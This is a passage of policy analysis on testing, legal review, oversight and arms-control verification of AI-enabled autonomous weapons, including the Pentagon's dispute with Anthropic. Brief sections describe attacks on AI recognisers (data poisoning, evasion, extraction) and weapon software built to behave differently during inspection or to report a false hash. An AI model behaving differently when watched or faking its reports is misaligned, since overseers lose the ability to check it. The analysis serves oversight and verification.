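A weapon's overall failure rate is an average,

*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … ,

where each *w* is the share of missions that take place in one kind of situation and each *f* is the failure rate in that situation. Trials estimate this average for the mix of situations that the testers chose, but the enemy can change the mix.

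Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of situation, and the drone attacks the wrong thing in only one of them, perhaps when a certain farm machine stands beside a certain jammer, but always does so there. Its failure rate is 0.1 percent. If testers run 300 randomly chosen trials, there is a 74 percent chance that none will include that situation, and they will correctly report a rate below 1 percent. An enemy who discovers the weakness can raise the failure rate to 100 percent by putting the machine and the jammer beside every target. The testers' figure holds only for the original mix of situations.

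To protect against such an enemy, testers would need a separate limit for each situation. At 300 clean trials each, 1,000 situations would take 300,000 trials. Being 95 percent confident about all the situations at once would take nearly a million trials, and the result would still cover only the situations tested.

No list of test conditions can be complete. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, at a research institute that supports the Pentagon, describe a "state-space explosion" in autonomous systems, meaning that inputs, memory contents, missions and possible actions combine in an enormous number of ways. Ten conditions with five settings each, such as five kinds of weather and five kinds of camouflage, give almost 10 million combinations.

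The manual suggests combinatorial testing, which systematically covers interactions between conditions. A few dozen well-chosen trials can include every *pair* of settings in that example, so they would probably expose a drone that fails whenever fog and a low sun occur together. They could easily miss a failure that occurs only when fog, a low sun and a sheet-metal shed are all present. An enemy may also introduce an eleventh condition that the test plan didn't include.

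Test results are most reliable for limits that an enemy can hardly influence, so 3,000 trials without a failure provide much more assurance for a timer set at launch than the same number do for a camera that recognises tanks.

### What red teams find

A red team plays the enemy and tries to defeat the weapon. The best-known example involved a detection system rather than a weapon. Paul Scharre recounts in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) that DARPA engineers spent several days training a system to detect people, using Marines walking around. Eight Marines then tried to reach the system undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

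The system had learned to recognize walking Marines, and it would probably have done well in a test with more of them. The exercise showed within hours that such a result would have been little help in predicting whether the system could detect Marines who were trying not to be noticed.

The Marines' test produced counterexamples, as red teams do, rather than a failure rate. All eight Marines succeeded, but they had picked their own methods, so the result does not mean that the system would miss every intruder. One person under a cardboard box is enough to disprove the claim that nobody can approach undetected, but no number of failed attempts would prove it, because the red team may only have lacked time, skill or imagination.

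Engineers can at least record how much effort an attack took. If a red team needs an afternoon to fool the first version of a drone and three weeks to fool the second, the second is probably harder for an enemy to fool too. The comparison is fair only if the attackers were equally skilled and had the same access to the software both times. Because enemies recover crashed drones, it is prudent to assume they can study the real program.

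The manual requires some of this testing. Tests of how well an AI-enabled system survives attack must include data poisoning, which corrupts the data the program learns from, and evasion, which deceives the finished program. They must also include interrogation and extraction, in which an attacker questions the program or draws information out of it. The guidebook adds automated searches for unusual failures. A search program could vary the light, angle and camouflage in a simulator until the drone selects a bus as a target. It can try far more combinations than a team of Marines, but it could test a cardboard box only if someone had put one in the simulator.

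Fixing each counterexample improves the weapon, though perhaps only a little. The detection system, once retrained on pictures of boxes and fir trees, might recognise those and still miss a person under a blanket. The useful evidence comes from having a new team try new tricks after the fix.

### Each update weakens the evidence

Suppose an army has run 3,000 trials of a drone without a failure, which supports a failure rate below 0.1 percent. The developers then retrain its recogniser on new pictures. Strictly speaking, the army has no trials of the new version. If the change was small, the old results are still some evidence about it, but how much is a matter of judgement. Even a small change to the training pictures can alter a program's behaviour in unexpected places.

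If developers update the software every month and testers can run 300 trials a month, the most testers can show from each version's own trials is that its failure rate is below 1 percent, however many years the programme lasts.

The directive therefore requires more tests after a change. Testers must confirm that the change has not degraded critical safety features, using automated tools where feasible. One method that takes little effort is to run the new version on every recorded situation that the old one handled correctly. This reveals abilities that the update has broken, but not new mistakes in unrecorded situations.

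Testers must also identify any new "operating states". Suppose a drone has five states: transit, search, attack, return and disarmed. A table showing which state may follow which has 25 entries. If an update adds a sixth state, in which the drone circles without satellite navigation, the table grows to 36 entries. A mistake in one of the 11 new entries could let the drone go directly from circling to attacking without a usable position. Each new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change to the table may require another operational trial of the whole weapon, both at the direction of the operational test office.

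Retraining a drone's recogniser may change what the drone attacks without adding a state or changing the table. Only the more general duties to test changes cover such an update, so how thoroughly people test it depends on whether they treat recognition as a critical safety feature.

If the program that enforces the fence and the deadline runs on its own chip, and an update leaves it unchanged, most of the evidence about it remains valid. Testers can then concentrate on the parts that changed. The guidebook recommends this kind of isolation.

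But delaying an update can also do harm. Suppose an enemy finds a way to make an army's drones attack the wrong target on 20 percent of missions, and the army flies 50 missions a day. Engineers produce a fix, and testers can run 30 trials a day.

| Choice | Wrong attacks over ten days |
|---|---|
| Keep flying the old version until the fix has passed 300 trials | 100 |
| Release the fix after one day and 30 clean trials | Probably no more than about 55 |
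| Ground the drones until the fix has passed 300 trials | 0 |

Thirty trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 10 percent, but that is still better than a known rate of 20 percent. If the army insists on flying, releasing the fix early is the safer choice. Grounding the drones is safer still for bystanders, but it gives the enemy ten days without drone attacks. The manual calls for supporting a fourth option, going back to an earlier version or a safer mode. That works when an update caused the problem, but not when the old version is vulnerable to the same trick.

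### Monitoring after fielding

Combat provides many more missions than any test programme, under conditions chosen by a real enemy. The directive requires the owner of a weapon to watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. Under the manual, testers should also detect "data drift" early, when what the weapon encounters no longer resembles the data behind its earlier results. Winter or a new kind of camouflage might cause this.

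Combat records are incomplete. A loitering munition destroys its camera when it explodes, and if jamming has cut its link, its operators may never learn what it hit. Suppose 10,000 munitions are launched and analysts can confirm what 2,000 of them attacked. If 20 of those hit the wrong thing, the observed error rate is 1 percent. The other 8,000 are more likely to have met heavy jamming, so their error rate may be much higher. Navigation logs and pictures from a second drone would help show what those munitions hit, but both add cost to a weapon that armies want to be cheap.

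### Legal reviews

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. The directive requires a legal review when the department acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Weapons that need senior approval get a preliminary review before development and a full one before fielding.

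Lawyers have to ask, among other things, whether a user can direct the weapon at a particular military target. The answer hardly depends on the place for a rifle, but for a drone that attacks anything resembling a tank, it depends heavily on how many tractors and lorries are nearby. The lawyers therefore need error rates for the places where the army will use the drone. They might approve it only on condition that it operates within a small geofence and a short time limit.

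The law of war sets no maximum failure rate. A weapon with no failures in 300 trials could still make one wrong attack in 100, and someone who does not know this could easily take the test result to mean the weapon is safe. A reviewer should therefore see the upper limit on the failure rate and the list of tested conditions along with the number of failures.

Updates also complicate the review. The directive covers modifications but does not specify whether a retrained recogniser is one. Reviewing every monthly update would overwhelm the lawyers, but without any further review the weapon could become something they never approved. A workable compromise would be to set out in advance what triggers a new review, such as a new target class or an error rate above a stated level.

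Lundgren and Wood consider a weapon that keeps learning in use almost certainly untestable. A military could avoid the problem by having its drones collect data in the field without learning from it, then retraining the software centrally and testing it before release.

### Cuts to the test office

Testing takes people, and the Pentagon now has fewer of them overseeing it. The armed services usually run the trials, while the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves plans for the programmes on its oversight list and independently judges the results.

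In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. An official told DefenseScoop that it previously had 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects, and its appendix shows that the number of authorised civilian posts had partly recovered by January 2026.

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
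|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Posts in air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Posts in cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Programmes overseen per post | 3.0 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

The last row divides the number of programmes under oversight by all civilian posts, using the 2024 list of 265 programmes for the first column and the 2025 list of 173 for the others. The load per post would have risen more if the office were not overseeing a third fewer programmes. Figures for the size of the cut to the office vary. The letter from Senator Warren's office, also signed by Representative Donald Norcross, gives a starting point of 126 authorised civilian posts and a budget cut of almost 80 percent.

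Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Ending a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. The staff's colleagues had just lost their jobs, which may have influenced their views, and GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that reached troops because of these changes. Still, a ship specialist assessing a drone's recognition software is less likely to notice that all 300 trials took place in good weather.

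Quick programmes receive the least oversight. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a route for buying weapons that skips some of the usual steps. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that, as of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes. Some of the office's staff fear that the services could use this route to avoid certain tests. Directive 3000.09 gives the services no such exemption for autonomous weapons, but most of these programmes have no independent office to notice if a service tests too little.

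The office has also taken its public reports off its website, according to Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

### The audit of AI oversight

A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, came out in October 2026. It covers the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" programme, which is meant to make all the department's AI trustworthy, from office software to target recognition. A small division helps the rest of the department with assessment, testing and monitoring. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

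The department had also left 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan unfinished by April 2026. It had aimed to complete 76 percent by the end of fiscal year 2025 but had reached about 55 percent half a year later, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). GAO found that officials counted finished tasks but had no measure of whether Responsible AI was being put into practice.

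GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and four had not identified operational risks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO warned against generalizing from these ten projects, out of at least 378, to the whole department, and the results do not show how many of the ten were weapons. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing problem and give its coordinating council clear duties.

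### The case for faster testing

Hegseth justified the cuts by saying the test office performed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Some former officials thought the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, since the services still test their own weapons (quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025). GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But Robert Behler, who ran the office during the first Trump administration, said the cuts would keep it from meeting its obligations to Congress, CBS News reported.

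There is a good argument for speed that does not depend on these cuts. A weapon can't protect anyone while it is still in trials, and if the trials take three years, they may measure how well it copes with jammers that the enemy has since replaced. GAO itself found in December 2025 that Pentagon policies for most weapons spending largely lacked practices that help programmes deliver sooner, such as involving testers early.

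Drones also allow more trials. CNAS argues that the department should adapt its safety rules for tests of uncrewed systems, because a failure does not endanger a pilot in the same way. Drones can also be cheap enough to use up in large numbers. At $2,000 each, 3,000 one-way trials would use up $6 million worth of drones, while the same number of trials with a $1 million missile would cost $3 billion. A military that used the savings to run more trials could test faster and gather stronger evidence.

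Cutting a programme from 300 failure-free trials to 60 raises the highest plausible failure rate from 1 to 5 percent. That may be acceptable over an empty desert, but a commander near a town would want to know about it. A service under pressure to field its own drone is not the ideal source of that information. This is the strongest reason to keep an independent testing office, even if the office could work faster.

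A military that needs a new drone urgently could accept weaker evidence and set narrower limits to match. After 60 clean trials, it might allow the drone to hunt only in a small area that reconnaissance has just checked, for ten minutes at a time. It could then expand the area and the time as clean missions accumulate, and tighten both limits again after a major update or a new enemy tactic. The guidebook's idea of certifying a system task by task is similar. But commanders will want wider limits soonest where the fighting is heaviest, which is also where the earlier trials are least likely to apply.

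## Whether limits last, and whether outsiders can check them

A drone may be set to hunt for targets only in a small area for ten minutes, but someone can load a different file the next day that lets it hunt across a whole province. Anyone who approves the drone with narrow limits needs to know how easily others can widen them. Checking the limits is harder for a rival government because it can't see the file.

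### Hardware and settings

Some limits come from how a weapon is built, and others are settings that its users can change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, contrasts blunt physical limits, such as a missile's maximum range, with finer ones that a computer enforces. Its example of a finer limit is a hypothetical nuclear missile that disables itself when it enters a certain country's airspace, even though its target there is within range.

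| Limit | What imposes it | How someone could widen it |
|---|---|---|
| Range and endurance | Fuel, engine and airframe | Redesign the weapon, or launch it from closer |
| Number of attacks | Number of warheads | Launch more munitions |
| Sensing only radar signals | The seeker | Fit a different seeker |
| Attacking only certain radars | A stored library | Load a new file |
| Area | The stored corners of the fence | Load a new file |
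| Time | One stored number | Change the number |
| Supervision | An operating mode and a working link | Change the mode |

Hardware limits last because changing them usually takes months and costs money, but they are far too loose to replace settings. A munition that flies at 200 kilometres an hour for nine hours could come down anywhere within 1,800 kilometres of its launcher, an area of about 10 million square kilometres. A setting that confines it to a box 20 kilometres on each side reduces that area to 400 square kilometres, but someone can change the setting in a minute.

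Hardware can also make a limit impossible. The experimental Russian drones that Ukrainians recovered this year had no antennas, so no operator could have supervised them in flight, whatever the drones' settings.

### How settings widen

Several modest changes to a weapon's limits can combine into a large one. Suppose an army doubles the width of the munition's box to 40 kilometres, its time limit to four hours and its library to twenty types of radar. Doubling the box's width quadruples its area, so if radars of all types are spread evenly and switch on at random, 16 times as many signals will match the library within the new limits. These will include signals from civilian radars that share a signature with a listed one.

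Changing a weapon's mode can matter even more. The Army went from forbidding Patriot's automatic mode to making it the default just by changing its instructions.

### Re-approval and waivers

The Department of Defense tries to control such changes by sending some modified weapons back to the senior officials who approved them. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or likely enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved version, so that it falls outside the earlier approval. Comparing each version with the approved one, rather than with the previous update, should stop a programme from making a large change in many small steps, as long as someone keeps track of the cumulative change.

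That list omits the size of the area and the length of the mission. Moving a drone from a desert to a town changes its operating environment, but extending its search over the same desert from two hours to nine may not. The longer search would then need a new review only if officials had written a maximum time into their approval. They would be wise to set maximums for both time and area.

Someone must also decide what counts as substantial. The directive's working group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior approval, but only when a military service or another part of the department asks. A service that adds one radar to a library of ten may reasonably see no need to ask, and may make the same judgment about each later addition.

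Commanders must use each weapon in a way that fits its design, testing, training and approval. If a weapon was exempt from the senior review because an operator supervises it, a commander can't switch it to an unsupervised mode without specific approval. But these rules work only if people follow them, and the directive does not require a lock that would prevent the switch.

In cases of urgent military need, any of four senior officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review. The waiver covers only the review and its checklists, so the separate requirements for testing, a legal review and limits on time and area stay in force. However, the directive sets no end date for a waiver. In a long war, nearly every new drone could meet an urgent need, so waivers could become routine.

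### The pressure to loosen limits

Jamming encourages commanders to loosen limits partly because it hides the resulting mistakes. When jammed munitions abort, the commander knows that the attacks were lost. If the munitions carry on instead, some hit the wrong thing, but the commander may never find out because the link is down. A commander who judges by visible results will probably let them carry on.

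An army whose weapons wait for approval may lose to one whose weapons do not, so each side has a reason to remove the delay before the other does. According to The Cipher Brief, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told Senator Joni Ernst that the framework for governing autonomy "absolutely needs updating", citing the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war in Iran. His examples were machines that look for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and a space-based interceptor that might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile releases decoys.

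These examples support different rules for different weapons, and Michael himself spoke of different levels of risk. An interceptor that must act within 90 seconds leaves little time for a group to deliberate, and few civilian objects look like a missile leaving its launch site. Neither example is a reason to loosen the limits on a drone that hunts vehicles near a town.

The main counterargument is that commanders have their own reasons to keep limits tight. They need to know where a weapon will be and what it will attack, because their own troops and aircraft operate in the same area. Armed forces can tighten limits quickly after a weapon kills their own people, as the Air Force did with Patriot in 2003.

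Commanders want predictable weapons for their own troops' safety, but this motive protects civilians much less. A Russian commander who sends a drone to a Ukrainian city does not risk hitting Russian soldiers there. A weapon with broad limits can also be predictable, since a commander can predict that it will attack every lorry in a province. If self-interest is the main restraint, limits will probably stay tight near the front and loosen far behind enemy lines, where there are often more civilians.

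### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Autonomous Warfare Command, the Pentagon's newest institution for these weapons, will make frequent changes easier. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026. Hegseth said the lesson from Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", and promised to move decisions and money closer to frontline units. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each military service will also set up a component command.

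A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. The memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained sets four deadlines:

- *4 December 2026*: send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on careers in robotics.
- *31 December 2026*: confer with Congress about the command's powers.
- *7 January 2027*: nominate a commander.
- *1 October 2027*: begin operating.

The command needs legislation, but the memo notes that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

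Weapons can be adapted quickly without loosening their limits. Engineers who respond quickly to a new jammer may prevent mistaken attacks. Specialists who stay in the field for years could address Hawley's complaint that the Army moved Patriot soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient.

Approval may not keep up with changes to the weapons. Suppose frontline units want a substantial change to a drone every six weeks, and each senior review takes three months. Officials who review one change at a time would finish four a year, while units would request eight or nine. To keep up, officials could work faster, grant waivers or treat fewer changes as substantial. It would be safer to approve a range of changes in advance, with a maximum area and time and a list of target classes. Units could then adapt the drone freely within those limits.

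### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also restrict how an army uses its product. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use", the Arms Control Association reports.

In months of negotiations, Michael put scenarios to Anthropic, such as a Chinese hypersonic missile and a drone swarm, and the company offered an exception for each. He objected that case-by-case exceptions could not work because he could not predict every use over the next 20 years, SecurityWeek reported. He also feared that a safeguard might stop the software in the middle of a fight. Until recently, Claude had been the only AI model authorised for classified settings, according to Fortune (2026), so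 the military had no ready replacement. Michael also argued that the law and the department's own rules on autonomy were sufficient safeguards, Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

Anthropic's chief executive answered in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. But he argued that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that the necessary guardrails do not exist. He said the department had not accepted the company's offer to work with it on reliability. As far as he knew, the two restrictions had not slowed the military's use of Claude.

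The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March under two laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. The majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The dissenting judge argued that a supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.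 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it.

Anthropic and the Pentagon both appealed to reliability but had different errors in mind. Anthropic worried about a weapon attacking the wrong thing, and the Pentagon worried about software stopping when soldiers need it. Designers face the same choice between errors when they decide whether a jammed munition should abort. Neither side published error rates. Amodei listed uses of Claude such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, but how well it works for those tasks would not show how a weapon running on it would perform.

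Michael's objection to exceptions is reasonable, since nobody wants to negotiate with a supplier during an attack. But officials also work case by case under the directive, approving particular weapons and reviewing them again after large changes. The deeper disagreement is over who should decide. Government officials answer to voters and Congress, which is a strong argument for leaving the decision to them. Anthropic could reply that the rules Michael relied on are easy to change. In June, the White House ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

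A supplier's restriction lasts only while the buyer has no alternative. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to SecurityWeek. A restriction in one company's contract can therefore delay a use of AI, but is unlikely to prevent it unless the other suppliers adopt the same restriction.

### What an inspector can see

American officials can read the software in their own drones, but a rival government usually can't, so it has to decide whether to believe that the limits exist.

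Arms control has mostly dealt with things that inspectors can count or measure. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors counted missiles, checked serial numbers and watched the other side destroy its missiles, as *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) describes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says the inspectors could also tell types of missile apart by measuring neutrons, and argues that AI has no comparable test.

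A geofence with four corners can be stored as eight coordinates in 64 bytes of memory. An inspector could weigh, photograph and X-ray a drone without learning the coordinates or whether the drone's software checks them. Two drones from the same production line can look identical even if only one has a geofence.

An inspector could ask to read a drone's program, but the owner has good reason to refuse, because the code might also reveal how the drone recognises targets and therefore how to deceive it. *The GPT Dilemma* notes that INF Treaty inspections worked partly because inspectors could learn enough without seeming likely to uncover other secrets. Anti-tamper measures make inspection harder still, because a chip that erases its keys when someone opens the casing keeps out inspectors as well as spies.

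Flying a drone at its geofence would show whether it turns back that day. But the owner could write software that behaves differently during an inspection. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, which detected emissions tests and polluted less during them.

A more promising method uses a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the software. Two governments could agree on a version, and inspectors could later check its hash without reading the code again. However, inspectors have to get the hash from the drone itself, and its owner could build a chip that reports the right hash while running different software.

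Detecting tampering is an unsolved problem even for much simpler devices. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) examines the neutron counters that inspectors used under New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia. The host country stored the counters between visits, which gave it opportunities to tamper with them. Inspectors mainly checked that the counters responded to a known neutron source, and did little or nothing to look for tampering in the software. A drone with a camera and a neural network has many more places to hide a change.

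Even a perfect inspection is valid only until the next software update. If loading new software takes five minutes per drone, 20 technicians can change 1,000 drones in a little over four hours. The change would not show up in satellite images the way a new missile base might.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. He concludes that, with substantial preparation, verifying agreements on AI might be no harder than the nuclear verification states have managed. He focuses mainly on AI developed on thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to monitor than small drones that an army can scatter across a front and destroy in use.

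Inspectors could still check physical limits, such as a drone's fuel capacity or the number of its warheads. They could also confirm that a drone without an antenna has no radio supervision, although an antenna would not prove that anyone supervises it. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a workshop's proceedings, notes that efforts to detect misuse of AI have focused on hardware because software spreads easily and evades monitoring. A treaty could therefore cap a munition's endurance at one hour more easily than it could require a geofence. But the cap would also rule out long searches over empty sea, where they do the least harm.

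*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that no higher authority enforces arms control agreements, so states mostly rely on reciprocity. A government that breaks an agreement can expect others to do the same. If nobody can see whether a weapon's limits are switched on, a government may switch off the limits on its own weapons merely because it suspects its rival has done so.

### Weapons that cannot attack first

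Patell and Guest discuss a more ambitious idea, the "active shield", which they take from Eric Drexler's work in the 1980s. An active shield is a weapon with built-in constraints that limit or prevent its offensive use, for example one that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Patell and Guest want to reduce the risk that rivals start a war out of fear of future American weapons based on AI.

They set three conditions. First, rivals must be confident that the constraints are real, that nobody can remove them and that the owner is not building unconstrained replacements. Second, the constrained weapons must make up a large enough share of the arsenal. Third, neither the owner nor an enemy should be able to deceive the weapon about whether an attack has happened.

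A government that wanted to strike first could unlock its own shield by firing a few harmless rockets at it. An enemy would instead try to hide a real attack so that the shield stayed locked. Patell and Guest add that each side might push for unlocking conditions that it secretly knew how to fake.

They think a geofence would be easier to agree on, because the weapon has to determine only its location, not who started a war. That is true, but a geofence meant to reassure a rival has to withstand tampering by the weapon's owner, who has plenty of time to work on it. A technician could mount a small spoofing transmitter beside the drone's antenna, so that the drone registers a position at home while it flies over a foreign capital. Encrypting the satellite signals would not reassure the rival if the owner also ran the satellites.

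Locks on nuclear weapons are a partial precedent. They stop a person from using a weapon without authorisation but, as Patell and Guest acknowledge, not the military as a whole, which has the codes.

For cheap drones, the condition about replacements is the hardest to meet. Ukraine built nearly 2 million in 2024, or more than 5,000 a day, so a country with similar factories could replace a constrained fleet within weeks. The idea is more plausible for weapons that are few, large and slow to build. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such constraints today. They argue that even an imperfect constraint could help if a rival is unsure of American intentions and only needs some reassurance.

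### Sealed records

A government could instead seal a record of each mission and open it only if someone disputes an attack. The Senate's draft would require American weapons to keep records of how they select targets, but a foreign government would want proof that nobody wrote the record after the accusation.

A hash can provide this proof. Before launch, the army adds a long random number to the mission file, which contains the fence, deadline and target library, and sends a hash of the file to a neutral organisation. The random number prevents anyone from finding the contents by guessing likely fences and comparing hashes. After a disputed attack, the army hands over the file and the organisation checks that it produces the same hash. If someone has moved even one corner of the fence, the hashes will not match.

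The check proves that the file existed before the launch, but not that the weapon loaded or obeyed it. A flight recorder would help, though the explosion may destroy it, and a spoofed drone would record a false position. The army could also leave some missions out. Serial numbers on wreckage would make that riskier, because investigators could ask for a particular drone's file.

An army would have some reason to take part. If an enemy lured one of its drones into attacking a clinic, the army could use the sealed file to show that it had set a narrow fence somewhere else. It would have to disclose the fence, but it could keep the target library secret if it had sealed the two separately.

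### Declarations

Governments can also declare their limits by publishing their rules, describing how their weapons behave when they lose contact, or inviting foreign officers to a demonstration. These steps take little effort and may prevent misunderstandings, especially if a rival would otherwise assume that a drone that has lost contact will keep attacking.

A declaration binds a government mainly by putting its reputation at stake. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it. A promise may also not survive a change of government. Patell and Guest warn that revising Directive 3000.09 to reassure rivals could backfire if those rivals took the revision as a sign that the United States had learned something new about what AI can do.

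Declarations are more useful when they cover behaviour that others can observe. If a government promises to keep its armed drones at least 50 kilometres from a neighbour's early-warning radars, the neighbour can check with those radars. Estonia counted 39 entries by Ukrainian drones without access to their software. The neighbour cannot tell from such a count whether a drone crossed a line because of jamming, a faulty geofence or an order, but the count gives it a reason to ask.
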